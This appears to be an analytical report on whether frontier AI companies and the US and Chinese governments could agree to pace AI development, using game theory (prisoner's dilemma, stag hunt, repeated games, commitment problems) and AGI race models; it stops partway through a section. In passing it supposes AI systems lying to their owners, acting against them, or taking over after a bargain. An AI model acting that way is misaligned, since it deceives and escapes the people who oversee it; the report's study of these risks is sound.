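# Can a few AI developers and states cooperate, and would repeated interaction keep them to it?

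## The players, what they would have to agree on, and the two opposing views

Coordination on frontier AI means that the leading AI companies and governments agree on how fast to build it and what to use it for. Research on the subject draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on the history of cartels and arms control. A handful of organisations train the most capable systems. Several of the people who run them say that AI could do enormous harm but keep building it, often explaining that a rival would otherwise get there first. Some observers accept this explanation and think that competition, between companies and between the United States and China, would break any agreement to hold back. Others doubt it because so few people are involved and they will have to deal with one another for years.

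### The players and the terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models as capable, or nearly as capable, as the best so far. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. The blogger thezvi (2026) remarked in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was the one company conspicuously missing.

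The Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They release many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it without asking its maker. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, as its open-weight models are catching up.

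The US and Chinese governments are also players. Each can put every developer on its territory under the same rule at the same time, which no company can do. A company that fears its domestic rivals can therefore ask its government to impose a common rule, but no authority can make a rule for both governments.

The most discussed item that developers and states could agree on is pacing, which means holding development to a speed that safety work and institutions can keep up with. A pause is the extreme case, in which development stops. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes how this could work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails the tests, its developer stops certain research and development, and the other developers stop related work once they hear of it. They study the capability, put precautions in place and resume only on set conditions.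 Such a scheme depends on honest tests and prompt notices, so it needs verification, which means that each party can check, by inspection or technical means, that the others are keeping the agreement.

A broader agreement would also limit how much power people hand to AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue that pay for human participation in the economy. And the parties would have to promise not to use AI to overpower one another, for instance by disabling a rival's computers or armed forces. Without that promise, they would be reluctant to agree to pacing, because nobody wants to hold back while a rival builds a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the others can no longer punish its holder or catch up.

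These items differ greatly in how many parties must agree to them. Very few companies can train a frontier model, so very few have to pace development. But every firm, ministry and army that uses AI decides whether to hand it work and authority. The small number of players is therefore a good argument that cooperation can control the speed of development, but a much weaker argument that it can limit how far AI displaces people, unless governments or developers restrict that displacement at the source.

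### The argument that competition wins

Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that economies and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need people to run. Payments for labour have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending, which people mostly finance by working, is around 70%. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the soldiers might refuse an order. A state that can live off oil revenue depends less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them.

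If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, a firm that required human approval for its investments and purchases would move more slowly than a rival that left those decisions to software, and it would lose business. A state that relied on human planners and soldiers would fall behind one that did not. As Kulveit and colleagues put it, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." The result would be disempowerment, which is humans' lasting loss of influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work that gave them influence. This could happen without anyone wanting it.

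Researchers call an AI system aligned when it does what its developer or owner wants, and most work on AI safety tries to align one system at a time. Kulveit and colleagues claim that this would not be enough. Even if every system followed its instructions, the economy as a whole could drift away from what people need, because those instructions come from competing organisations.

The paper gives several reasons to doubt that people would notice this and stop it. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend part of the profit on lobbying and persuasion, which shifts the state and public opinion that ought to restrain them. The more a limit on AI requires people to give up, the more anyone gains by evading it. Limits also work badly unless most countries adopt them. If only some countries forgo the economic benefits, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose people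 have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps whose success depends on international coordination.

This qualitative argument identifies a direction of pressure but doesn't estimate its strength, and whether a few determined governments could resist depends on that strength. *Gradual Disempowerment* is also disputed for other reasons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in this and similar scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a large assumption here because a pause would interrupt progress. The scenarios therefore assume that the developers have already failed to agree on a pause.

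### The argument that a few people could stop it

In *An easy coordination problem?*, a short post on the AI Impacts blog, Katja Grace (2026) asks what makes coordination difficult in practice. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are among those who appear to be giving in to the race while calling AI a huge and imminent risk. Grace asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if these four talked it over and decided on one, and whether they couldn't win over the other people they need and work out the verification and policing. They would also need the leader of China, and she asks whether they cannot reach him, whether no incentive would move him, or whether they have nothing he wants.

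Grace does not answer these questions. She gives no design for verification and no terms that Beijing might accept. But her post does shift the burden of proof. People often say "arms race" as if the phrase settled the matter, and Grace asks them to name the specific step at which a negotiation between identifiable people would fail.

A year earlier, Tom Davidson (2025) had made a similar point against Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes written over a couple of days. He accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence once nobody needs their labour, but he cannot see how the people at the top would lose theirs. He writes that a small number of countries and companies dominate AI, and that dozens of people control them. If their AI systems are aligned, those people can have truthful advisers who warn them where things are heading.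 They would have every selfish reason to stop, and governments can regulate companies. He calls their situation "very likely an iterated prisoners dilemma" and says that this kind of repeated game allows a stable cooperative solution. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

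Some of this confidence depends on conditions that could fail. Owners and politicians must be able to find out what AI systems are doing on their behalf, which requires systems that do not tell serious lies. AI systems must not acquire strong property rights before anyone knows they can be trusted with them. The great powers must stay out of a war so desperate that risking humanity looks reasonable. While these conditions hold, shareholders can redirect the AI labour they pay for, and politicians can drop a policy whose results are plainly terrible. It is then hard to imagine every human losing power, and much easier to imagine a few people keeping all of it.

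In that second story, even a successful agreement would not necessarily protect the people left out of it. Two governments and half a dozen companies could make a deal, keep it for decades, and stay in control of their AI systems, while leaving everyone else with no influence.

### The replies

Knowing where a race leads does not remove the reasons for running it. The employees who signed the statement of July 2026 are about as well informed as anyone could be, and they wrote, as Axios reported, that no laboratory can slow down on its own because of "intense competitive pressure". Truthful advice would have told them nothing new. Davidson could fairly answer that the signatories were asking for exactly the joint arrangement he has in mind, but they did not yet have it.

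The harm may also result from many parties' choices combined, each of which looks defensible on its own. A chief executive who finds one department doing something destructive can close it. But if the company needs that practice to keep up with its competitors, closing the department makes the company fall behind while the practice continues everywhere else.

Kulveit, replying under Davidson's post, disputed the premise that dozens of people control the large states and companies. In his view, the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than they control it. His example is the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the King's name although the King has long had almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings did notice they were losing power, and that Charles I fought Parliament to keep it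 and was executed. So the example may show that rulers see the loss coming and resist, which is closer to what Davidson expects, except that these rulers lost.

The same doubt applies to Grace's four executives. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis keep their positions only as long as boards, investors or a parent company want them there, and those backers have paid for progress in AI. Musk owns more of what he runs but still needs capital from people who expect growth. Axios attributes roughly 40% of the American stock market to the AI narrative, and a third of US wealth depends on those shares. A joint pause would protect each company from its competitors, but it wouldn't protect the executives from their own shareholders, whose AI investments would all fall at once. These pressures don't make a pause impossible, but the claim that "the four of them could simply decide" leaves out the people who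 could replace them.

One of Kulveit's co-authors raised two more problems in the exchange with Davidson. The first is that leaders may knowingly accept a bad long-term bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power followed by their AI taking over. Each leader who does this puts pressure on the rest, since even a far-sighted player has to survive the short run. The second is that cooperation produces gains, and there is no obviously correct way to divide them. A freeze at today's level suits whoever is ahead, while a company or country in second place will want to catch up first. They may fail to agree on a deal even if both would prefer some deal to none.

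Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view, and found it more persuasive than he had expected. In this scenario, hundreds of senior people across about twenty frontier companies and several geopolitical blocs would have to agree. They do not expect to die, which weakens their motive to cooperate. Old grievances keep them from deals that look good for both sides, and they cannot verify one another's AI systems. Davidson grants that coordination might be hard, "for all i know", but expects power to be concentrated enough to make it easier than in this scenario. The argument depends heavily on the number of players, which open-weight releases increase.

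David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author of the disempowerment paper, frames the disagreement as a question of how hard it is to coordinate. He concedes that an AI system that really served its owner might find a way to keep that owner out of a destructive race, and he is not certain of his own side's claim. If coordinating is easy, he thinks things may go well, but if it is hard, the players could end up in such a race even though they see the danger. His framing seems better than asking whether coordination is possible, because hardly anyone in these exchanges says it is impossible.

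### The dispute as a game

A small table shows the structure of the problem for two developers, A and B. Each chooses between pacing and racing, where racing means developing AI as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work. The numbers are payoffs, which represent only how much each player likes each outcome.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
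| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. To defect is to break an agreed or expected restraint for one's own gain, here by racing.

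Mutual racing is also the only equilibrium of this game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If every player is racing, one that switches to pacing drops from 1 to 0. If every player is pacing, one that switches to racing rises from 3 to 5, so mutual pacing is not an equilibrium. A promise to pace therefore changes nothing unless something else makes breaking it worse for the player than keeping it.

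If the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 2 and the others stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and only 2 by racing. If B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. There are two equilibria, mutual pacing and mutual racing, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A believes B will pace with probability p, pacing gives A 3p on average and racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so pacing is better when p is above one half. With the original payoff of 5, racing gives 4p + 1, which exceeds 3p for every value of p, so A would race however much it trusted B.

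Whether the laboratories are in "the classic prisoner's dilemma", as Axios says, depends on how much each values winning alone. Someone who believes that a reckless race would kill the winner along with everyone else cannot value winning at 5. If Grace's four executives mean what they say about the danger, they may be in a stag hunt. In that case they lack assurance about one another, which verification can supply. But for an executive who trusts only his own company's safety methods, winning is the best outcome, both for himself and, he thinks, for the world. One such player is enough to make mutual racing the only equilibrium again. If A values racing alone at 5 and B values it at 2, A races whatever B does, and B's best response is to race too.

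The table leaves out two things that came up in the exchanges. It has a single cooperative outcome, whereas real negotiators would face many, each with a different division of the gains. It also describes a single choice, whereas developers and governments are in something closer to a repeated game, in which the same players face the same kind of choice many times and can respond to what the others did before. A developer that takes the payoff of 5 this year may face rivals that race every year after. That loss can outweigh the gain if the developer cares enough about those later years and the others find out in time.

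Davidson's claim about a stable solution depends on that proviso, and Grace's depends on the players reaching a deal. Testing these claims therefore requires evidence on whether these companies and governments can reach an agreement when they disagree about the danger and about who should give up what, and whether the agreement would last once one of them saw a chance to gain by breaking it.

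## When repetition makes cooperation stable: the general theory

Developers who decide every few months whether to hold back can threaten to stop if their rivals do. Economists worked out when such a threat is enough to keep a bargain, largely while studying firms that collude on prices. Political scientists later applied their results to treaties.

### The threat that holds a bargain together

The simplest threat is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Whether it deters defection depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, a payoff of 3 in the round after that is worth 2.43, and an endless series of 3s starting this round is worth 30. In general, a payoff of R in every round is worth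 R/(1 − δ).

Let T be the payoff from defecting alone, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. If B plays grim trigger and A paces for ever, A gets R/(1 − δ). If A races, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

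δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 from the earlier table, the discount factor must be at least 2/4, or 0.5, for cooperation to be stable. For a player with a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14, so the player keeps it. At 0.3, keeping it is worth about 4.3 and breaking it about 5.4, so the player breaks it.

B has reason to carry out the threat because, once A has raced, B expects A to keep racing, and B's best reply is to race too.

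The discount factor depends on more than patience. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, lists unstable governments, elections and shifting domestic pressure among the reasons a state may give the future little weight. A chief executive whose board might dismiss him next year has a similar reason, even if he is patient by temperament.

### What repetition permits

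James Friedman proved in 1971 that patient enough players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-round game. They do this by returning to that equilibrium forever after a breach. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a broader result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. A player's floor is the lowest payoff the others can force on him when he responds as well as he can. In a two-player game, any feasible pair of average payoffs above these floors can arise in equilibrium if the discount factor is close enough to 1. With more players, the result needs an extra condition, which makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment. Economists call such results folk theorems.

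In the table the floor is 1, because a player who races gets at least that much. Permanent mutual pacing gives both developers well over the floor, but much less equal arrangements also exceed it. Suppose both developers pace in odd rounds, and in even rounds A races while B paces. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B still prefers this to a permanent race, so if both developers are patient enough, this arrangement is also an equilibrium.

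Permanent racing is also an equilibrium. If B will race whatever happens, A can do no better than to race too, and this holds at every discount factor. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold of 0.5. Below 0.5, the players defect in every round. At 0.5, cooperation becomes possible, but permanent defection remains an equilibrium. Rasmusen (1992) sums up the theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has "many different equilibrium outcomes". Davidson was therefore right that an iterated prisoner's dilemma allows a stable cooperative solution, but that is a weak claim. Two developers that have always raced and expect to keep racing are already in equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them to leave it.

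### Late discovery and more players

The derivation above assumes that B learns of A's defection after one round. Suppose instead that A can race for k rounds before B finds out. A then receives T in each round of this detection lag, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With a lag of four rounds, δ⁴ must be at least 0.5, which means A must give a loss four rounds away at least half the weight of the same loss today. This requires a δ of at least about 0.84.

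Fearon derives the equivalent condition for two states in continuous time. With the payoffs used here, the yearly discount rate multiplied by the detection lag in years must stay below about 0.69. Halving the lag therefore helps as much as halving the discount rate, and it is easier to shorten the lag through inspections than to make politicians more patient. The condition is also surprisingly lenient, since a government that discounts at 10% a year could tolerate a lag of almost seven years. But this holds only because the model assumes that a cheater gains a fixed amount each year and becomes no harder to punish over time. A developer that secretly raced for seven years would very likely be harder for its rivals to punish by the end.

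Adding players also raises the threshold. In the textbook case, n identical firms share a market at the monopoly price. If the total profit is 1 per round, each firm gets 1/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one round, and then a price war reduces everyone's profit to zero. Keeping the price up is worthwhile if (1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to collusion.

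Slow detection of cheating harms cooperation more when a market has many firms, because a firm with a small share has more to gain from each round in which its cheating goes unnoticed.

| Firms | Discount factor needed if rivals react after 1 round | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The last row matches the twenty or so frontier companies in the scenario Davidson constructed to argue against his own view. The numbers don't apply directly to AI developers, because one that breaks a pacing agreement does not immediately take all of its rivals' business. But the reason for the pattern still applies, which is that each additional party reduces each member's share under the agreement relative to what a single cheater can take.

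### False alarms

In the cases so far, a player may learn of a breach late but is never wrong about whether one occurred. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study firms that cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls both when a firm overproduces and when customers buy less. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then go back to limiting output.

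In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce, so it knows that weak demand caused the low price. It joins the price war anyway. If firms excused low prices whenever they believed no one had cheated, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. Green and Porter therefore argue that repeated price wars may be part of how a successful cartel keeps its members from cheating, rather than evidence of failed cartels, as is commonly thought.

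The pacing game shows how large this loss can be. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and real breaches are always detected, but in one round out of twenty the evidence points to a breach that never happened. Under grim trigger, a false alarm eventually starts a permanent race, so the agreement is worth about 23.8 to each player instead of the 30 it would be worth without false alarms. If the players race for only two rounds after an alarm and then go back to pacing, it is worth 28.4. Cheating would bring 27.4, so two rounds of punishment are enough to deter it. One round is too short, because cheating would then bring 29.5 and complying 29.1. When evidence is unreliable, a good agreement therefore keeps punishment short and sets in advance when cooperation resumes.

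Cooperation is also easier to sustain when players can tell who cheated. In Green and Porter's market, a low price does not identify the cheater, and even if it did, the other firms could not punish that firm without hurting themselves too. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) proves that patient players can still reach any outcome the ordinary folk theorem allows if the evidence can distinguish one player's deviations from another's. Its central condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one must never produce the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. An inspection that could show only that someone had trained a forbidden model, and not who, would not meet this condition.

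### A known ending, and a punishment nobody wants

Suppose both players know that round 100 is the last. Neither can punish the other afterwards, so both race in round 100. They will do so whatever happens in round 99, so they have no reason to hold back in round 99 either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so the only equilibrium is for both to race throughout.

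Few economists take this result literally. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that anecdotes and experiments suggest players do cooperate when the number of rounds is large but finite. One possible reason they discuss is that each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is not purely calculating and will cooperate until someone breaks the agreement. Even a calculating player then has reason to keep a reputation for behaving that way. Fearon adds that the unravelling depends on both sides knowing exactly when the last round is and knowing that the other knows it. If each round instead has some chance of being the last, that chance lowers the discount factor. A player who weights the next round at 0.98, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it will never come, has an effective discount factor of 0.88. At a 50% chance, the factor is 0.49, which is too low to sustain the agreement.

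Cooperation does not unravel in the stag hunt version of the game. Mutual pacing is an equilibrium of the last round even when that round is considered by itself, so the first step of the unraveling argument fails. This is another reason to care how much each developer values winning alone.

Another weakness of grim trigger is that it hurts the player who carries it out. After A defects, both sides get 1 in every future round when they could get 3. A might apologise and propose a fresh start, and B would gain by agreeing. But if A expected B to agree, the threat would not have deterred A. The usual equilibrium test does not detect this problem because it checks only whether one player would gain by changing course alone. Fudenberg and Maskin require that punishing be in the punishers' own interest, which they ensure by threatening to punish anyone who fails to punish. This does not solve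 the problem when all the players would prefer to abandon the punishment together.

One remedy is a punishment that compensates the victim. Suppose that after A defects, A must pace for one round while B races, and then both return to pacing. B gets 5 in that round, so it would not want to waive the punishment. A gained 2 by cheating and loses 3 in the following round, so it gains nothing overall if the discount factor is at least 2/3. If A refuses the punishment, it faces the same one a round later, and at that discount factor it does better to accept. The threshold is higher than the 0.5 that grim trigger needs, but the threat is much more credible. The punishment works only if B can still use its round of racing to make up what it lost.

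### When one defection can end the game

Everything so far depends on a next round in which the victim can retaliate, and a player with a decisive lead no longer faces one.

Let the discount factor be 0.9 again. Suppose a developer that defects has a probability q of winning outright, after which it earns 5 in every round for ever. With probability 1 − q the rival catches up in time, and both race from then on. Winning is worth 50, failing is worth 14, and honest pacing is worth 30. Cooperation survives only if

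50q + 14(1 − q) ≤ 30,

which means that q must be below 16/36, or about 0.44.

In the ordinary repeated game, more patience makes cooperation safer. Here it helps only up to a limit. The highest tolerable q, the chance that a surprise dash succeeds, is 1 − 1/(2δ), which is 0.44 at a discount factor of 0.9, 0.495 at 0.99, and never more than one half. Patience makes a player care more about both the years of punishment if its dash fails and the years of dominance if it succeeds. Even a very patient player would therefore break the agreement once it thinks that a dash is more likely to win than to fail.

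The size of the prize matters just as much. If the winner earns 10 a round instead of 5, the ceiling falls from 0.44 to about 0.20. If the winner earns less than about 2.8 a round, perhaps because its hastily built systems might act against it, cooperation remains stable even when victory is certain.

The ceiling of 0.44 on q is also too high in one respect, because it treats the race after a failed defection only as a penalty, worth 1 a round, when a player can win such a race. Suppose each racer has a 10% chance per round of winning outright, and the loser gets nothing from then on. Being in the race is then worth 19.6, almost twice as much as before, so the threat of starting one deters defection less, and the ceiling drops to about 0.27.

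Fearon notes the same difficulty in civil wars. Factions that share a country will deal with each other for decades, which should make a bargain between them easy to enforce. But the faction that first controls the state may be able to eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently, so that they can no longer retaliate. Expecting to meet many times is therefore weak evidence that a bargain will hold if one party can end the relationship.

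### Promises that a stronger player will not keep

One possible answer is for the player who expects to come out ahead to promise the other a share of the gains in return for restraint. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why such promises can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. Fighting destroys things, so there is always some division of the undamaged total that both sides would prefer to war. Powell argues that they may still fight because of a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them will later have reason to break it.

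In a simple example, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every round, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. War gives the winner everything but destroys a fifth of it. The weaker state would win a war today with probability 0.3, but because its power is growing, it would win with probability 0.8 from the next round on.

The stronger state can expect 0.7 × 8, or 5.6, from attacking now. To prevent the attack, the weaker state can hand over this round's entire benefit, worth 1, and promise more later. But from the next round on, it could get 0.8 × 8, or 6.4, by fighting, and it will not honour any promise that leaves it with less. That leaves at most 3.6 for the other side, which is worth 3.24 today. The best credible offer is therefore 4.24, which is less than 5.6, so the stronger state attacks. Both would have preferred a peaceful split of 7 and 3, but the rising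 state cannot commit to it. If its chance of winning were to rise only to 0.5, it could credibly offer up to 6.4, and the stronger state would accept a deal.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would save. He finds this mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. A declining state may start a preventive war against a rising one. A state may also strike early because striking first gives an advantage. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe this second case as a choice between using the advantage and letting it pass to the opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Conceding a source of strength, such as a strategic mountain range, can have the same effect because it makes the next demand harder to refuse. If fighting is costly, though, such concessions lead to war only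 when they cause a fairly large jump in strength.

A pacing agreement could be a concession of this sort. If a leading developer slows down, its rivals can catch up, and they cannot easily make a credible promise not to overtake it. If the leader keeps going, it cannot easily make a credible promise to share power once nobody can force it to. But Powell's condition concerns the size of the shift in power per round, which pacing reduces. Slower development would therefore make the parties' later promises more believable, though they have to agree to it while development is still fast.

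Two additions to Powell's model apply to the players described earlier. In the first, a state's ruling faction keeps power more easily after winning a war than after settling, so it may choose war even though settling would be better for the state as a whole. Executives are in a similar position if they keep their jobs by staying ahead and might lose them by agreeing to a freeze. In the second, a state that must pay for arms indefinitely to deter an attack may prefer a single attempt to remove the threat. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. A pacing agreement would impose a similar continuing expense if it required everyone to stay ready to race at a moment's notice.

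The theory does not fit every war. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that a rising state should wait, since it will be stronger later, yet weak and rising states have gone to war, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. Their objection is about who attacks, and credible promises are still hard to make. But it is a reason not to assume that the player who is catching up will be the patient one.

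### Why a long future makes the terms harder to settle

All of this concerns whether players will keep an agreement, but they must first settle on one of the many that the folk theorem allows.

Fearon models the two problems together. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Each prefers a different deal, both prefer either deal to none, and each holds out in the hope that the other will concede. Once one does, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, with grim trigger as the threat. A higher discount factor makes more deals enforceable, as before. But it also makes both sides hold out longer, because the winner will enjoy the better terms for longer and a deal next year is worth almost as much as a deal today.

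In one of his examples, a state's gain over having no deal is about 20% larger under the better deal than under the worse one. If the states discount the future at 10% a year and play the equilibrium with the most delay, they reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. In his formula, the average wait is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so it is two years at 5% and ten years at 1%.

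This depends on Fearon's assumption that only two deals are possible. If the parties can propose any compromise and know each other's preferences, they agree at once in standard models. If they are unsure how badly the other side needs a deal, some equilibria again involve long delays, because a party holds out to show that it can wait. Fearon himself says that bargaining theory gives no clear answer here. His result shows that there is a real pressure towards delay, but not how strong it will be in a given negotiation.

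Fearon's main historical example is the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union expected to face each other for a long time and still raced. In a June 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up without getting enough in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to bear the costs of the race until the other side conceded. Matthew Evangelista, whom Fearon cites, concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get. The memo fits Fearon's reading because Dulles was waiting for better terms, but one official's memo is not enough to show what the whole government wanted.

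Fearon also warns against inferring too much from negotiations that took place. Governments rarely bargain seriously over a deal they expect the other side to break. The talks historians can study are therefore mostly those in which enforcement looked manageable, so disagreement over terms appears to be the main obstacle. If frontier developers or the two governments are not negotiating over pacing, they may be holding out for better terms or may think no terms would hold, and an outsider could not tell which from the lack of talks alone.

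A two-year pacing agreement would leave the parties less to fight over than a permanent one. States settle temporary matters, such as a joint intervention in currency markets, much faster than they settle borders. But if the parties expect every renewal to copy the first agreement, they will bargain over the first as though it were permanent, and if they expect no renewal, they will know which round is the last.

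## Models in which the choice to race is made once

If the first very powerful AI system settles who wins, there may be no later rounds in which to punish anyone, and developers and states get only one real choice about how fast and how carefully to build it. Researchers have modelled that choice since 2013 and still disagree about whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. They also give opposite answers on whether a worse catastrophe would make anyone slow down. Most of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about the payoffs.

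### More teams and more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest of these models. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

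Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), as long as this is below 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about how safe its own victory would be. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

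If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up has no reason to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), it wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

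The formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher µ means that skill matters more and skimping on safety matters less. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

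A pacing agreement needs inspections, which could do harm in this model if they revealed who is ahead. But inspectors mainly have to find out whether a developer is taking the agreed precautions, so they might avoid much of the problem by reporting on compliance without disclosing capability. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other when they need an agreement.

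Enmity (e) in the model is the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing, divided by the gap between the payoffs from winning and catastrophe. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9, then e is 2/10, or 0.2. With µ at 1, even five teams take full precautions if they know nothing about capabilities. If every team knows all the capabilities, the risk of catastrophe is still 19% for two teams and 39% for five. A worse catastrophe makes these teams more careful, but they still cut precautions when they know the race is close.

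### How competition moves money from safety to speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

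In the model, a firm can also expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, reaching AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

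Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on which side of that cutoff the market is on. With few competitors, they can lower the risk because firms spend part of them on safety, but with many competitors they raise it. A government that limits computing power could therefore make a small market more dangerous. The economists see more promise in reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, or in a cautious public project that private firms would not have to race against.

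They also find that a firm can gain by committing itself to caution. Here firms choose how fast to go, and each has less reason to hurry when a rival slows down, so a believable promise by one firm slows the rest. In the two-by-two prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, B's best reply is the same whether A races or paces. Such a promise is hard to make believable, since a company can move engineers from safety work to speeding up development without outsiders noticing.

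### When a worse catastrophe restrains both sides

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated AGI programme. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents harms ranging from misuse to loss of control.

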